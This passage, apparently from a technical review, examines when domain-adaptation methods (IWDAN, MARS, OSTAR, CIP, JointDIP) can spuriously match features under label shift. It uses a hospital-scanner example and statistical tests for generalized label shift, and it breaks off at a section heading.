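Training on source labels pushes $\varepsilon_S$ towards 0 and therefore $\varepsilon_T$ towards 1. At both hospitals, half of the patients are diseased, so the true class weights are 1. IWDAN would estimate these weights correctly, and its discriminator loss would be the same as DANN's. The lowest combined error that any classifier can reach, which is a term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, rises from 0 for the raw measurements to 1 for the features.

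Reflecting the target patients' measurements with $g(x) = 2-x$, instead of shifting them, would solve the problem. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now the diseased patients at both hospitals have features above 0.5. GLS therefore holds, and one classifier labels every patient correctly.

The shift and the reflection give the same source error, discriminator loss and class weights. If the diseased target patients were those above 1.5, the shift would be correct and the reflection wrong. The unlabelled measurements would be the same in either case, so measuring more patients would not help to choose between the two.

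A preference for simple functions does not clearly favor the shift or the reflection either. The shift seems simpler if each hospital has its own feature extractor. But if both hospitals share one continuous extractor, the shift requires it to fall from 1 to 0 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, where there are no patients, while the reflection lets it stay at 1.

### Discarding information and hiding a lack of overlap

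A network can also completely reverse the classes just by keeping the wrong information. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. A patient is diseased if $x_2$ is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain, but patients are otherwise spread evenly. The representation is allowed to keep only one measurement.

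Each measurement on its own is uniform between −1 and 1 at both hospitals, so keeping either one matches the domains perfectly. If the network keeps $x_2$, it can diagnose everyone correctly. If it keeps $x_1$, it learns that negative values mean disease, which is right for every source patient and wrong for every target patient. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls measurements like $x_1$, whose relation to the class reverses between domains, "label-flipping features."

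In this problem, the same combination of measurements has the same diagnosis everywhere, and a representation, $x_2$, both matches the domains and determines the diagnosis. $x_2$ also satisfies GLS. But as Johansson and colleagues point out, the observed data do not distinguish $x_2$ from $x_1$, so no adaptation method is guaranteed to find $x_2$ from the first two conditions alone.

They also prove a bound that isolates the cause of the failure. It assumes covariate shift on the raw inputs and a loss between 0 and $M$:

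$$\text{target loss} \;\le\; \text{reweighted source loss} \;+\; M\,d_{\text{supp}} \;+\; \eta.$$

The reweighting in the first term uses the ratio of target to source density at each feature value, not the class weights. Where the source density is below a chosen threshold, the weight is 1. The support divergence $d_{\text{supp}}$ measures how much more probability the target has than the source in those sparse regions. The last term, $\eta$, is the extra target loss caused by differences between the domains in the class probabilities that the same features imply.

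The first two terms can be zero for both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The third is 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_1$, so it accounts for the entire difference in target error. The first two terms can be measured from source labels and unlabelled target inputs, but calculating $\eta$ requires target labels.

The extra loss arises because a representation can give the same features to inputs with different diagnoses. The probability of disease given those features then depends on how common each input is, which may differ between the hospitals even if no individual scan's diagnosis changes. Keeping only $x_1$ merges patients with positive and negative $x_2$, but at any given $x_1$, source and target patients have opposite signs of $x_2$.

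An invertible representation avoids this problem because it merges nothing. Invertibility is not necessary, though, since $x_2$ preserves the class probabilities while discarding $x_1$, so Luo and Ren's claim that only a bijection preserves them is too strict. An invertible map also cannot bring together scans that do not overlap. The shift in the interval example is invertible within each hospital, but it merges patients from different hospitals.

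Alignment can also hide a lack of overlap. If the target features match the source features completely, $d_{\text{supp}}$ is zero, even if no target scan resembles any source scan. Suppose that 76 of 100 target patients are healthy, 19 have the known disease and 5 have a disease that never occurs at the source. To achieve a complete match, the network must place these five in one of the two existing clusters. If it places them among the diseased, the estimated disease rate is 24% and the discriminator does no better than chance, so nothing in training indicates that these patients have a new disease.

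Distances between distributions can be misleading even before alignment. Johansson and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, the source covers every region where the target occurs, and in the second it does not. Only the first has enough overlap to identify the labels, yet a common kernel-based distance is smaller for the second. Their support divergence ranks the problems correctly, at 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second, but it can also be zero for learned features after a spurious match.

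In one experiment, Johansson and colleagues tested whether DANN loses the information needed to recognise the target classes or puts the classes in the wrong place. The source was MNIST, and the target was either MNIST or MNIST-M, which superimposes the digits on colour photographs. They removed more and more digits from the target and left the source unchanged. DANN's target error rose steadily, and on MNIST-M DANN eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

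They then kept DANN's features fixed and refitted only the classifier, using target labels. The refitted classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features still contained enough information to distinguish the digits, so most of DANN's error came from misaligning the target digits with the source classes. DANN used no class weights here, so the mismatch in class proportions probably caused much of this misalignment.

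Refitting would not correct every spurious match. If the 20 misplaced diseased patients have the same features as the 60 healthy patients in their cluster, the best refitted classifier would label everyone healthy and still miss every case of the disease.

### When a match is enough

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that the match does imply GLS under certain conditions. They assume that the feature space divides into one region per class, and that each region contains all patients of its class from both domains. Under this assumption, GLS holds if every class occurs in the target and the target features match the source features reweighted by the true weights.

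To prove this, take any part $E$ of the "diseased" region. Only diseased patients have features there, so the match gives

$$P_T(\text{diseased})\,P_S(Z\in E\mid \text{diseased}) = P_T(\text{diseased})\,P_T(Z\in E\mid \text{diseased}).$$

Dividing by the target's disease rate shows that diseased patients have the same distribution within the region at both hospitals. The same argument works for every other class.

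A hospital can check the source part of this condition, but the target part requires a classifier based on these regions to be right about every target patient, which is what the hospital wanted to establish. The theorem therefore cannot rule out a high target error. It shows that if the classes are already in the right regions, matching the overall distributions also matches the distribution within each class.

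Each region must also belong to the same class in both domains. Even if each target cluster contains only one class, the network could have swapped the clusters. With the true weights, only classes that are equally common in the target can swap without changing the totals, but with estimated weights, any classes can.

Theorem 3.4 replaces the perfect regions with a bound that allows for errors:

$$\max_y d_{TV}\big(P_S(Z\mid y),\,P_T(Z\mid y)\big) \;\le\; \frac{w_{\max}\,\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T + \sqrt{8\,D_{JS}\big(P_S^w(Z)\,\|\,P_T(Z)\big)}}{\gamma}.$$

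Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest class weight, and $\gamma$ is the rarest class's share of the target. The left side is the largest mismatch within any class, which is zero exactly when GLS holds.

The proof compares the probability that a patient has features in some set $E$ and belongs to class $y$ in the reweighted source with the same probability in the target. Replacing the true class with the predicted one changes the source probability by at most $w_{\max}\varepsilon_S$ and the target probability by at most $\varepsilon_T$. The predicted class is a function of the features, so the remaining difference is at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is at most the square root. Dividing by the target share of class $y$, which is at least $\gamma$, gives a bound on the mismatch within the class.

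In the running example, suppose GLS holds exactly, so the features match and the square root is zero. The source error is 15%, the target error is 12%, the largest weight is 1.6 and the disease rate is 20%. The bound is

$$\frac{1.6\times 0.15 + 0.12}{0.2} = 1.8.$$

Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, even though the true mismatch is zero.

Tracking false alarms and missed diseases separately gives a tighter bound. False alarms make up 8% of patients in both the reweighted source and the target, and missed diseases make up 4%, so the bound falls to $(0.08+0.04)/0.2 = 0.6$. These figures alone can't give a smaller bound, because two domains can have these error rates and matching features while the mismatch among diseased patients is exactly 0.6.

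The bound is also weak when there are many classes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the theorem to explain why the weights estimated from IWDAN-O's predictions come close to the true ones on the digits. They argue that GLS must hold because IWDAN-O's target error is nearly zero. But the rarest of ten classes makes up at most 10% of the target. IWDAN-O's target error of 3.2% on the task from reduced USPS to MNIST therefore makes the bound at least 0.32, even with no source error and a perfect match, which allows a considerable mismatch within a class.

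The features also have to match very closely. For the square root to add less than 0.1 to the bound at the target hospital, the Jensen-Shannon divergence must be below 0.00005. The best discriminator's loss would then be within 0.0001 of the loss from guessing. A practical discriminator's loss is unlikely to establish that the features match this closely.

More basically, the bound depends on the target error, which is unknown. If the features match and the source error is zero, Theorems 3.2 and 3.4 imply that GLS holds exactly when the target error is also zero. A hospital without target labels cannot check either condition. In the exchange of 20 diseased for 20 healthy patients, the hospital would expect zero target error based on its source error rates. Using that value in Theorem 3.4 gives a bound of zero, which would wrongly confirm GLS. With the actual target error of 40%, the bound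 is 2.

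## Extra assumptions that can exclude a spurious match

Unlabelled target data cannot reveal whether a method has exchanged healthy and diseased patients, so the method needs other information to rule this out. Researchers have tried the classifier's own predictions, the expectation that a new scanner moves each class only a short distance, and labelled data from several hospitals. The predictions do not help detect an exchange. The other two can help, but only under assumptions about the target that a hospital cannot fully check without labels.

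### Aligning each class with predicted labels

GLS is a condition on each class, so an obvious remedy is to align the features class by class. Because the target labels are missing, Luo and Ren's kernel method, KECA, does this using the classifier's own predictions as pseudo-labels.

Measuring the mismatch with pseudo-labels does not detect the exchange of 20 diseased for 20 healthy patients. All target patients in a cluster get the same prediction, and their features match those of the source patients in that cluster, so the measured mismatch is zero for both classes.

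Early mistakes can also reinforce themselves. Suppose that with the new scanner, the classifier is initially right about 75% of 800 healthy target patients and 80% of 200 diseased ones, so it flags 200 healthy and 160 diseased patients as diseased. Class-by-class alignment then pulls the features of all 360 towards those of diseased source patients, and pulls the features of the 40 missed cases towards those of healthy source patients. If the alignment succeeds completely, the classifier makes the same predictions with more confidence, and 240 patients still have the wrong diagnosis.

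Training can avoid a spurious match because networks tend to give similar scans similar features. When alignment moves correctly classified scans towards the right class, it can move similar misclassified scans with them. This helps if the predictions are right for most patients in each group of similar scans, which high overall accuracy does not guarantee. If the classifier wrongly flags 60% of one unusual kind of healthy scan, alignment may well move the other 40% to the wrong class too.

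### Matching clusters by the shortest distance

*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* proposes a method called MARS (Match And Reweight Strategy), which labels whole clusters of target patients instead of individuals. It assumes that the target features form one cluster per class and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the target features into as many clusters as there are classes, by hierarchical clustering (MARSc) or by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions (MARSg).
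2. Measure the distance from every source class to every target cluster.
3. Pair each class with one cluster so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is a small optimal transport problem.
4. Take each cluster's share of the target as the share of its class, and compute the class weights.
5. Train the network on the reweighted source, using a weighted Wasserstein distance to align the features. Repeat the weight estimate every ten training iterations.

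Let $S_y$ and $T_y$ be the source and target feature distributions of class $y$, and $D$ the chosen distance. The pairing is correct if

$$\sum_y D(S_y,T_y) \;\le\; \sum_y D(S_y,T_{\sigma(y)})$$

for every way $\sigma$ of rearranging the classes, with no ties. This condition, called cyclical monotonicity, holds if every target class is closer to its own source class than to any other. With squared distances between class averages, it also holds if the scanner moves all classes equally far in the same direction.

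The one-measurement example from Zhao and colleagues shows what the condition assumes. Source patients average −0.75 if healthy and −0.25 if diseased, while target patients average 1.75 if healthy and 1.25 if diseased. Suppose clustering has already separated the two target classes correctly.

| Pairing | Distance for each source class (healthy, diseased) | Total distance | Total squared distance |
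|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5, 1.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Swapped | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 |

Plain distances leave a tie, and squared distances favour the swapped pairing, which gets every target diagnosis wrong. If the diseased target patients had been the ones with higher measurements, the same calculation would have given the right answer. Choosing the shortest distance means assuming that the new scanner shifts the measurement without reversing it. That is often a reasonable guess, but the paper acknowledges that it has no method for checking the condition, because this requires the target classes.

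Even when cyclical monotonicity holds, it does not exclude a partial exchange of patients between classes. The paper's Proposition 2 is meant to show that the classes match if the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted source and the target is zero. But the proposition treats each class as indivisible, while the training loss compares pools of individual patients. Suppose the two source clusters are a distance of 1 apart, and the network places 10 of the 20 diseased target patients in the healthy cluster and 10 of the 80 healthy ones in the diseased cluster. Pairing each source class with the same target class gives average distances of $10/80$ for healthy patients and $10/20$ for diseased ones, a total of 0.625. The swapped pairing gives a total of 1.375, so cyclical monotonicity holds easily. The pooled features match and the weights are correct, but 20% of the target diagnoses are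 wrong.

With all 20 diseased patients exchanged, the totals are 1.25 for the correct pairing and 0.75 for the swapped one, so the condition fails. MARS would still find clusters of 80 and 20 patients that exactly overlap the source classes. MARS can prevent the network from swapping whole clusters, but it relies on each cluster containing only one class.

*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* compares MARS with IW-WD on 34 tasks. IW-WD estimates class weights the same way as IWDAN but aligns the features with a Wasserstein distance, so the results don't directly compare MARS with IWDAN. Among ten methods and settings, MARSc had the best average rank by balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over classes. Its average rank was 2.95, compared with 4.16 for no adaptation and 4.95 for IW-WD. MARSc also estimated the class proportions better than IW-WD in 12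 of 16 experiments.

Much of MARSc's advantage over IW-WD came from not doing worse than no adaptation. Averaged over the twelve Office-Home tasks, the published scores were 47.9% for MARSc, 47.4% for no adaptation and 41.5% for IW-WD. On the task from MNIST to USPS with unbalanced classes, IW-WD scored 94% to 96%, against about 90% for MARSc. Clustering also gets harder with many features or very rare classes, which is a concern for a hospital looking for an uncommon disease.

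### Moving the source features instead

IWDAN and MARS train one representation for both domains, so training can move target patients into the wrong cluster. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* proposes OSTAR, which avoids this by training the feature extractor on source labels and then freezing it. A second network, $\phi$, moves the source features to where the target features are. A new classifier then learns from the moved and reweighted source cases.

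Many maps could make the two sets of features coincide, so OSTAR looks for the one that moves the source features least:

$$\min_{\phi,\,p}\ \sum_y \mathbb{E}_S\big[\|\phi(Z)-Z\|^2 \mid Y=y\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y p_y\,P_S(\phi(Z)\mid Y=y) = P_T(Z),$$

where $p_y$ is the estimated share of class $y$ in the target. The paper proves that the solution is unique, matches every class and recovers the true proportions under four assumptions:

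- Each source class occupies its own region of the feature space.
- The solution carries each source class, as a whole, onto one target class.
- The correct pairing of classes has the smallest total distance, as in MARS.
- The feature distributions of the target classes are linearly independent.

A hospital can check the first assumption with its source labels, but the others depend on target classes. The second rules out the patient exchange. Freezing the extractor prevents alignment from creating an exchange, but it does not undo one that the extractor already produces. In that case, the map that moves the features least leaves every source feature where it is, which reproduces the target features exactly. But the healthy target patients are split between two clusters, so no map of this kind carries the healthy source patients onto them. The hospital could not detect this from the training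 loss.

The penalty on movement seems to help when class proportions change. On the MNIST-to-USPS task with the most unbalanced target, OSTAR scored 85.2% without the penalty and 88.6% with the penalty at its usual strength, compared with 86.7% for no adaptation. When the classes were balanced, the penalty made almost no difference (94.9% and 95.1%). A very strong penalty keeps the features in place, so the score returns to roughly that of no adaptation.

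The table gives balanced accuracy (%) on versions of the benchmarks with unbalanced classes. The researchers reimplemented the earlier methods with the same network architectures.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.1 | 42.5 | 74.5 | 50.6 |
| IW-WD | 93.2 | 50.7 | 77.3 | 54.9 |
| MARSg | 91.9 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| MARSc | 93.8 | 51.9 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
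| OSTAR | 88.4 | 49.1 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| OSTAR with information maximization | 96.7 | 58.8 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
| Wasserstein alignment with true weights | 96.4 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 58.0 |

OSTAR on its own was less accurate than IW-WD on all four benchmarks. Its best results came from adding information maximization, a training step that updates the classifier and then the feature extractor, favoring predictions that are confident for each target case and evenly spread over the classes. Adding the same step to IW-WD raised its VisDA score from 50.7% to 57.6%, so most of OSTAR's lead there did not come from the transport map.

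Rewarding evenly spread predictions is risky when a disease is rare. At the target hospital, perfectly correct predictions are 80% healthy and 20% diseased, and this term penalises them by 0.19 relative to an even split. On VisDA and the two Office benchmarks, the researchers unbalanced the source and left the target close to balanced, so the term did little harm. On the digits, they unbalanced the target instead. In the most unbalanced MNIST-to-USPS task, information maximization lowered IW-WD from 94.6% to 91.7% and MARSc from 95.1% to 93.8%, but raised OSTAR from 88.6% to 96.1%.

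The two papers' results for IW-WD also conflict. On Office-Home it was about 6 points worse than no adaptation in the MARS experiments and 4 points better in the OSTAR ones. The imbalances and implementations differed, so small differences in rank between these methods mean little.

### Finding features that several hospitals share

Labelled scans from several source hospitals let us directly compare the features of diseased patients at one hospital with those at another. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* uses this comparison. A representation consists of conditionally invariant components if its distribution within each class is the same in every source domain and in the target. This condition is GLS with more than one source, and the representation must again be useful for prediction.

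The conditional invariant penalty (CIP), an earlier method that the paper develops, looks for such components by minimising

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \varepsilon_m \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{kM^2}\sum_y\sum_{m\ne m'} D\big(P_m(Z\mid y),\,P_{m'}(Z\mid y)\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of sources, $\varepsilon_m$ is the error on source $m$ and $D$ is a distance between distributions. The target plays no part in this objective, so training cannot achieve a spurious match with it. The risk is that features shared by all the sources may still change at the target.

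The paper gives conditions that limit this risk in a simple model, in which each hospital shifts the average measurements of each class and the remaining variation is Gaussian noise. The target's shifts must lie in directions in which the sources already differ, and they must not be too large compared with those differences. The number of sources needed grows at least in proportion to the number of such directions. If the source scanners differ only in contrast, for example, a feature that depends on sharpness will look invariant but will change if the target scanner produces blurrier images.

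Importance-weighted CIP (IW-CIP) adds class weights in three steps:

1. Train a representation and classifier with CIP.
2. Use this classifier and the unlabelled target scans to solve the weight equation for each source.
3. Train a new representation and classifier on the reweighted sources, with the same penalty.

The classifier in step 1 is trained without target data, so the weights cannot become self-confirming as they can in IWDAN. The paper advises against repeating the steps because a second set of weights might be worse. The new classifier is likely to be less accurate on the unweighted sources, and there is no reason to expect its features to be more invariant.

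For any estimated weights $\hat w$, the paper proves that

$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\Big[\varepsilon_m^{\hat w} + \max_y\big|w_y^{(m)}-\hat w_y^{(m)}\big|\Big] + \Psi.$$

Here $\varepsilon_m^{\hat w}$ is the error on the reweighted source $m$, and $w^{(m)}$ contains the true class weights for that source. A classifier may give a particular prediction within a true class more or less often in a source than in the target. $\Psi$ is the largest such difference across all sources, permitted classifiers, predictions and true classes. In the earlier example with one source hospital, the new scanner lowers accuracy on healthy patients from 90% to 75%. The hospital can see only the reweighted source error, which is 14%. The largest error in the weights is 0.34 and $\Psi$ is at least 0.15, so the bound is at least 63%, while the target error is 24%.

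In a simulation with eleven balanced sources and a target in which one class made up 10% of cases, the weights raised CIP's accuracy on the target from 75.7% to 90.4%, but always predicting the common class would be right 90% of the time. IW-CIP's accuracy on the balanced sources was only 50.3%, so it had almost stopped predicting the rare class. In another simulation, where no component was invariant and the class proportions did not change, weights estimated through CIP lowered the accuracy of marginal alignment from 87.6% to 54.3%.

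### Using the shared features to guide alignment

CIP can be too cautious, because it discards any feature that varies between the sources, even one that would work well at the target. JointDIP, the new alignment method in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, tries to recover such features without letting in label-flipping ones. A feature $f(X)$ is label-flipping if, for some class $y$, its correlation with membership of that class has opposite signs in the source and target:

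$$\rho_S\big(f(X),\mathbf 1_{Y=y}\big)\cdot\rho_T\big(f(X),\mathbf 1_{Y=y}\big) < 0.$$

Suppose the source hospital usually scans diseased patients lying down and healthy ones standing, and the target hospital does the opposite. Posture is then a label-flipping feature. If both hospitals scan half of their patients lying down, posture has the same distribution in both, so marginal alignment does not rule it out.

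JointDIP first finds invariant components $Z_{\text{inv}}$ with CIP. It then trains a new representation $Z$ so that the pair $(Z, Z_{\text{inv}})$ has the same joint distribution in the source and target. This requirement excludes posture, because patients lying down tend to have the invariant signs of disease at one hospital and lack them at the other.

The patient exchange example shows how much protection this gives. Let $Z_{\text{inv}}$ record whether a scan looks normal. At both hospitals, 90% of healthy patients and 20% of diseased patients have normal-looking scans. Suppose first that the network chooses which patients to exchange regardless of whether their scans look normal.

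| Feature cluster | Normal-looking scans, reweighted source | Normal-looking scans, target |
|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 72 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| "Diseased" | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The clusters still have the right sizes, but the joint distribution no longer matches, so training with the correct class weights would penalise the exchange. A flexible network could avoid the penalty by exchanging only patients with the same sign: the 4 normal-looking diseased patients for 4 normal-looking healthy ones, and 8 abnormal-looking diseased patients for the 8 abnormal-looking healthy ones. Every count would match, but 24 of the 100 diagnoses would be wrong. The invariant sign therefore lowers the largest hidden error from 40% to 24%, and better invariant components would lower it further. The 24% is twice the error of the best classifier that uses the sign alone.

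Theorem 15 of the paper rules out the remaining exchange under stronger assumptions. Each patient's measurements must equal the average for that patient's class and hospital, plus noise, and the noise must have the same distribution for every class and hospital. All classes must be equally common in every domain, the new representation must be linear, and the joint match must be exact. If $Z_{\text{inv}}$ is also linear and has a different average for each class, then the new representation satisfies GLS.

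This is because a linear representation of such data can only move each class as a whole. If the joint distributions match, the source and target must have the same set of class averages. The averages of $Z_{\text{inv}}$ are fixed and different for each class, so they identify which average belongs to which class. JointDIP's error is then no greater than that of the best classifier using a linear $Z_{\text{inv}}$, provided that $Z$ has at least as many dimensions as $Z_{\text{inv}}$. For a nonlinear $Z_{\text{inv}}$, the theorem replaces the condition on averages with one on higher moments, which is harder to verify. A weighted version, IW-JointDIP, handles unequal class proportions, but the theorem does not cover it.

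### Tests on faces and tissue images

The smile-recognition tasks used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They had three source domains and one target domain, each with 20,000 images. The researchers varied how strongly smiling was correlated with a slightly open mouth and with colour rather than black-and-white images.

In the first task, an open mouth correlated with smiling at 0.9 in the last two sources and at −0.9 in the first source and the target. The correlation with colour ranged from −0.8 to 0.6 in the sources and was 0.8 in the target. The second task reduced the mouth correlations to 0.5 and −0.5, and the third made the colour correlations positive in every domain. The table gives target accuracy (%). Unless marked otherwise, the methods without CIP's shared features train on the last source, which resembles the target in colour.

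| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.7 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
| No adaptation, all sources | 77.2 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| Marginal alignment | 82.0 | 90.6 | 82.0 |
| CIP, all sources | 76.6 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| JointDIP | 87.3 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| Group DRO, all sources | 84.3 | 86.4 | 91.6 |

JointDIP beat marginal alignment by 5.3 and 6.7 points in the two tasks with a strong label-flipping feature, and made no real difference in the task with a weaker one. In task 1 it was far more accurate than CIP, so the shared features were useful for guiding alignment even though classifying with them alone did not work well. In task 3, simply training on all three sources was slightly better than JointDIP. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing source and uses no target images, was better still.

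In three other CelebA tasks, the mouth feature did not reverse, but the share of smiling faces changed from 50% in the sources to 25% or 75% in the target. Class weights estimated with CIP improved marginal alignment by 0.7 to 1.3 points, to about 95%. IW-CIP reached only about 90% in two of these tasks, compared with 94% for training on the last source alone.

The hospital data are more realistic, because nobody constructed the differences between domains. On Camelyon, with three source hospitals, marginal alignment scored 81.2% and JointDIP 82.7%. When both could also train on the unlabelled test images, the scores rose to 88.7% and 91.9%. The standard deviations over ten runs were 3 to 8 points, so the advantage is suggestive at best. The researchers also used labelled images from another hospital to choose the settings. JointDIP can also do worse than marginal alignment. In telling furniture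 from mammals in infographics, JointDIP scored 66.0% and marginal alignment 75.9%.

### When the target distribution can be recovered

More sources make it harder for a misleading feature to look invariant, but as Xu and colleagues warned, the data may still not identify a single answer. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the available data determine the joint distribution of features and classes in the target. They divide the learned features into causes of the label, effects of the label and other causes of those effects. They find that without this division, the learning problem is often underspecified, even if the features contain all the information about the label.

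Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, require less to stay the same. They allow the probability of disease given a patient's measurements $x$ to change between hospitals, as long as it has the form

$$P_e(y\mid x) = \rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big).$$

The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain $e$, so we can estimate it from hospitals with labelled data. The function $\psi_e$ may differ between domains, but it does not involve the label, so each hospital can estimate it from its own unlabelled patients.

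One way to obtain this form is to find a further measurement $M$ that the disease affects in the same way everywhere. Let $a_H(x)$ and $a_D(x)$ be the averages of $M$ in healthy and diseased patients with measurements $x$. The average of $M$ among all target patients with the same $x$ is a mixture of the two, and solving for the mixing proportion gives

$$P_T(\text{diseased}\mid x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_T[M\mid x]-a_H(x)}{a_D(x)-a_H(x)}.$$

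This has the same form as the correction for imperfect tests, applied separately to each value of $x$. Suppose a blood marker averages 1 in healthy 60-year-olds and 3 in diseased ones at all the labelled hospitals. If 60-year-olds at the target hospital average 1.4, 20% of them are diseased. The calculation still works if the disease has become more common in some age groups and rarer in others, which a single weight per class cannot represent.

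Only the averages of $M$ within each class need to be stable, and no network has to align the features of the two hospitals, so the patient exchange cannot happen. But the two averages must differ, and with $k$ classes this construction needs $k-1$ such measurements. The same values of $x$ must also occur in every domain, which is usually not true of images from a new scanner. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently beat the standard and invariance-based baselines they tried, in simulations and on data from a light tunnel, a physical optical system whose settings researchers can control.

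A marker that has been stable at every labelled hospital can still change at the next one. If the target laboratory's machine reads 0.4 too high for everyone, the 60-year-olds average 1.8 and the formula gives a disease rate of 40% instead of 20%.

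## Checking the invariance on deployment data

Once a classifier is in use, unlabelled scans arrive every day, and some patients later receive a confirmed diagnosis. The scans alone can reveal that GLS has failed, but comparing each class directly across domains requires diagnoses.

### What unlabelled features can reveal

By Lemma 3.1, if GLS holds, the target features are a mixture of the source's class distributions. The hospital does not know the mixing proportions, but it can test whether *any* proportions reproduce the target features, and if none do, GLS is false.

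In the earlier example, features are normal, borderline or abnormal, with shares of 90%, 8% and 2% for healthy source patients and 20%, 20% and 60% for diseased ones. The target hospital, where 20% of patients are diseased, could use either of two new scanners. Both lower the classifier's accuracy on healthy patients from 90% to 75% and leave diseased patients' features unchanged. Scanner A makes 15% of healthy patients look borderline instead of normal. With scanner B, healthy patients are 75% normal, 10.6% borderline and 14.4% abnormal. The table gives each feature value's share of target patients and the disease rate that would explain that share if GLS held.

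| Features | Share under GLS | Share with scanner A | Implied disease rate | Share with scanner B | Implied disease rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.0% | 64.0% | 37% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Borderline | 10.4% | 22.4% | 120% | 12.5% | 37% |
| Abnormal | 13.6% | 13.6% | 20% | 23.5% | 37% |

With scanner A, the three implied rates differ, so no mixture fits. The gap between the first and last rates is 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points given 1,000 target patients and 500 labelled source patients per class, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

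Scanner B also violates GLS, but a disease rate of 37% fits its features perfectly. Its healthy patients have the same feature distribution as a group of source patients that is 79% healthy and 21% diseased, so the target is still a mixture of the two source classes.

The classifier flags 36% of patients whichever scanner is used, so its hard predictions could not reveal a problem with either one. In general, $m$ feature values provide $m-1$ independent shares, and fitting the proportions of $k$ classes uses $k-1$ of them, leaving $m-k$ checks (one in this example). Hard predictions take only $k$ values, so they leave no checks, as with the weight equation. Averaging the predicted probabilities also gives only $k$ numbers, so it doesn't help, but the full distribution of those probabilities does provide extra checks.

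Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn this into a formal test for two classes and any continuous score $g(X)$. Their "weak prior shift" assumption is GLS for that score. The test works as follows:

1. Find the disease rate $p$ for which the mixture of the two source distributions comes closest to the target distribution. Record the remaining distance,
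$$T = \min_{0\le p\le 1}\ \max_z\ \big|\,p\,\hat F_D(z) + (1-p)\,\hat F_H(z) - \hat F_T(z)\,\big|,$$
where $\hat F_D$, $\hat F_H$ and $\hat F_T$ are the observed shares of diseased source, healthy source and target patients with scores up to $z$.
2. Simulate many data sets in which the assumption is true, by drawing scores from smoothed versions of the source distributions and mixing them at the estimated disease rate.
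3. Compute $T$ for each simulated data set, fitting $p$ again every time.
4. Take the share of simulated distances that are at least as large as the observed one as the p-value. (The published pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

Refitting $p$ matters because the fit makes the observed distance smaller than it would be at the true disease rate. For scanner A, the closest mixture has a disease rate of 29% and still differs from the deployment data by 5.4 percentage points. For scanner B, the distance is zero apart from sampling noise.

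Unlike this test, the shift detector of Lipton and colleagues assumes label shift and tests whether the class proportions have changed.

### Why a pass does not establish GLS

Simulations by Vaz and colleagues include a case like scanner B. In the source, scores average 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased patients, with the same bell-shaped spread. In the target, 60% of patients are diseased and their scores still average 2, while the average for healthy patients varies. The test rejects about 5% of the time when the healthy average is 0, as it should, and more often as that average moves away from 0. But the rejection rate drops again when the healthy average reaches 2, because healthy and diseased target patients then have indistinguishable scores, and a disease rate of 100% fits them perfectly.

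A spurious match also passes the check, no matter how many scans the hospital tests. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives another example, in which only target labels could show which of two projections of the data is invariant.

Nor does a pass guarantee that the fitted proportions are unique, which requires linearly independent class distributions, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) notes.

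### Frozen and adapted representations

IWDAN trains the features so that the target matches a reweighted source, which is also what the mixture test checks. If the hospital runs the test on the scans it used for training, it mostly learns whether training succeeded. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) uses the term "double dipping" for the general practice of choosing a statistical question and answering it with the same data.

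A flexible network can fit the target scans it was trained on better than new ones, so testing on them gives a p-value that is too high. Testing on target scans set aside before training restores the intended false alarm rate. The source patients must also be new to the network, because networks often separate the classes more cleanly on their training cases, and a comparison with those cases could reject GLS when it holds.

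If adaptation has produced a spurious match across the whole population, fresh scans will not reveal it, because new patients from that population will match as well. Suppose a hospital initially gives GLS a 50% chance of holding and uses a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the representation is frozen and the test would detect 80% of the ways GLS could fail, a pass raises the probability of GLS to $0.95/(0.95+0.20)$, or 83%. If training has instead made the pooled features match completely, the test passes 95% of the time whether or not GLS holds, so a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

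A representation fixed before anyone used the target data avoids this problem, whether it is a network trained only on the source or a general pretrained encoder. Its target features were not trained to match a mixture of the source classes, so a failure of GLS is more likely to show. The advantage disappears if the team tries many encoders or checkpoints and keeps one that passes the check.

An adapted network also counts as fixed beforehand for anything that changes after training. If the hospital replaces its scanner a year later, a mixture test on the new scans can be used to assess the effect of the replacement, but not whether the original match was correct. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the same principle to monitoring text classifiers. It freezes the reference scores before monitoring begins because its tests would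 not be valid otherwise. Its main detector compares all scores together, so a change in class proportions alone could trigger it.

### Testing richer features

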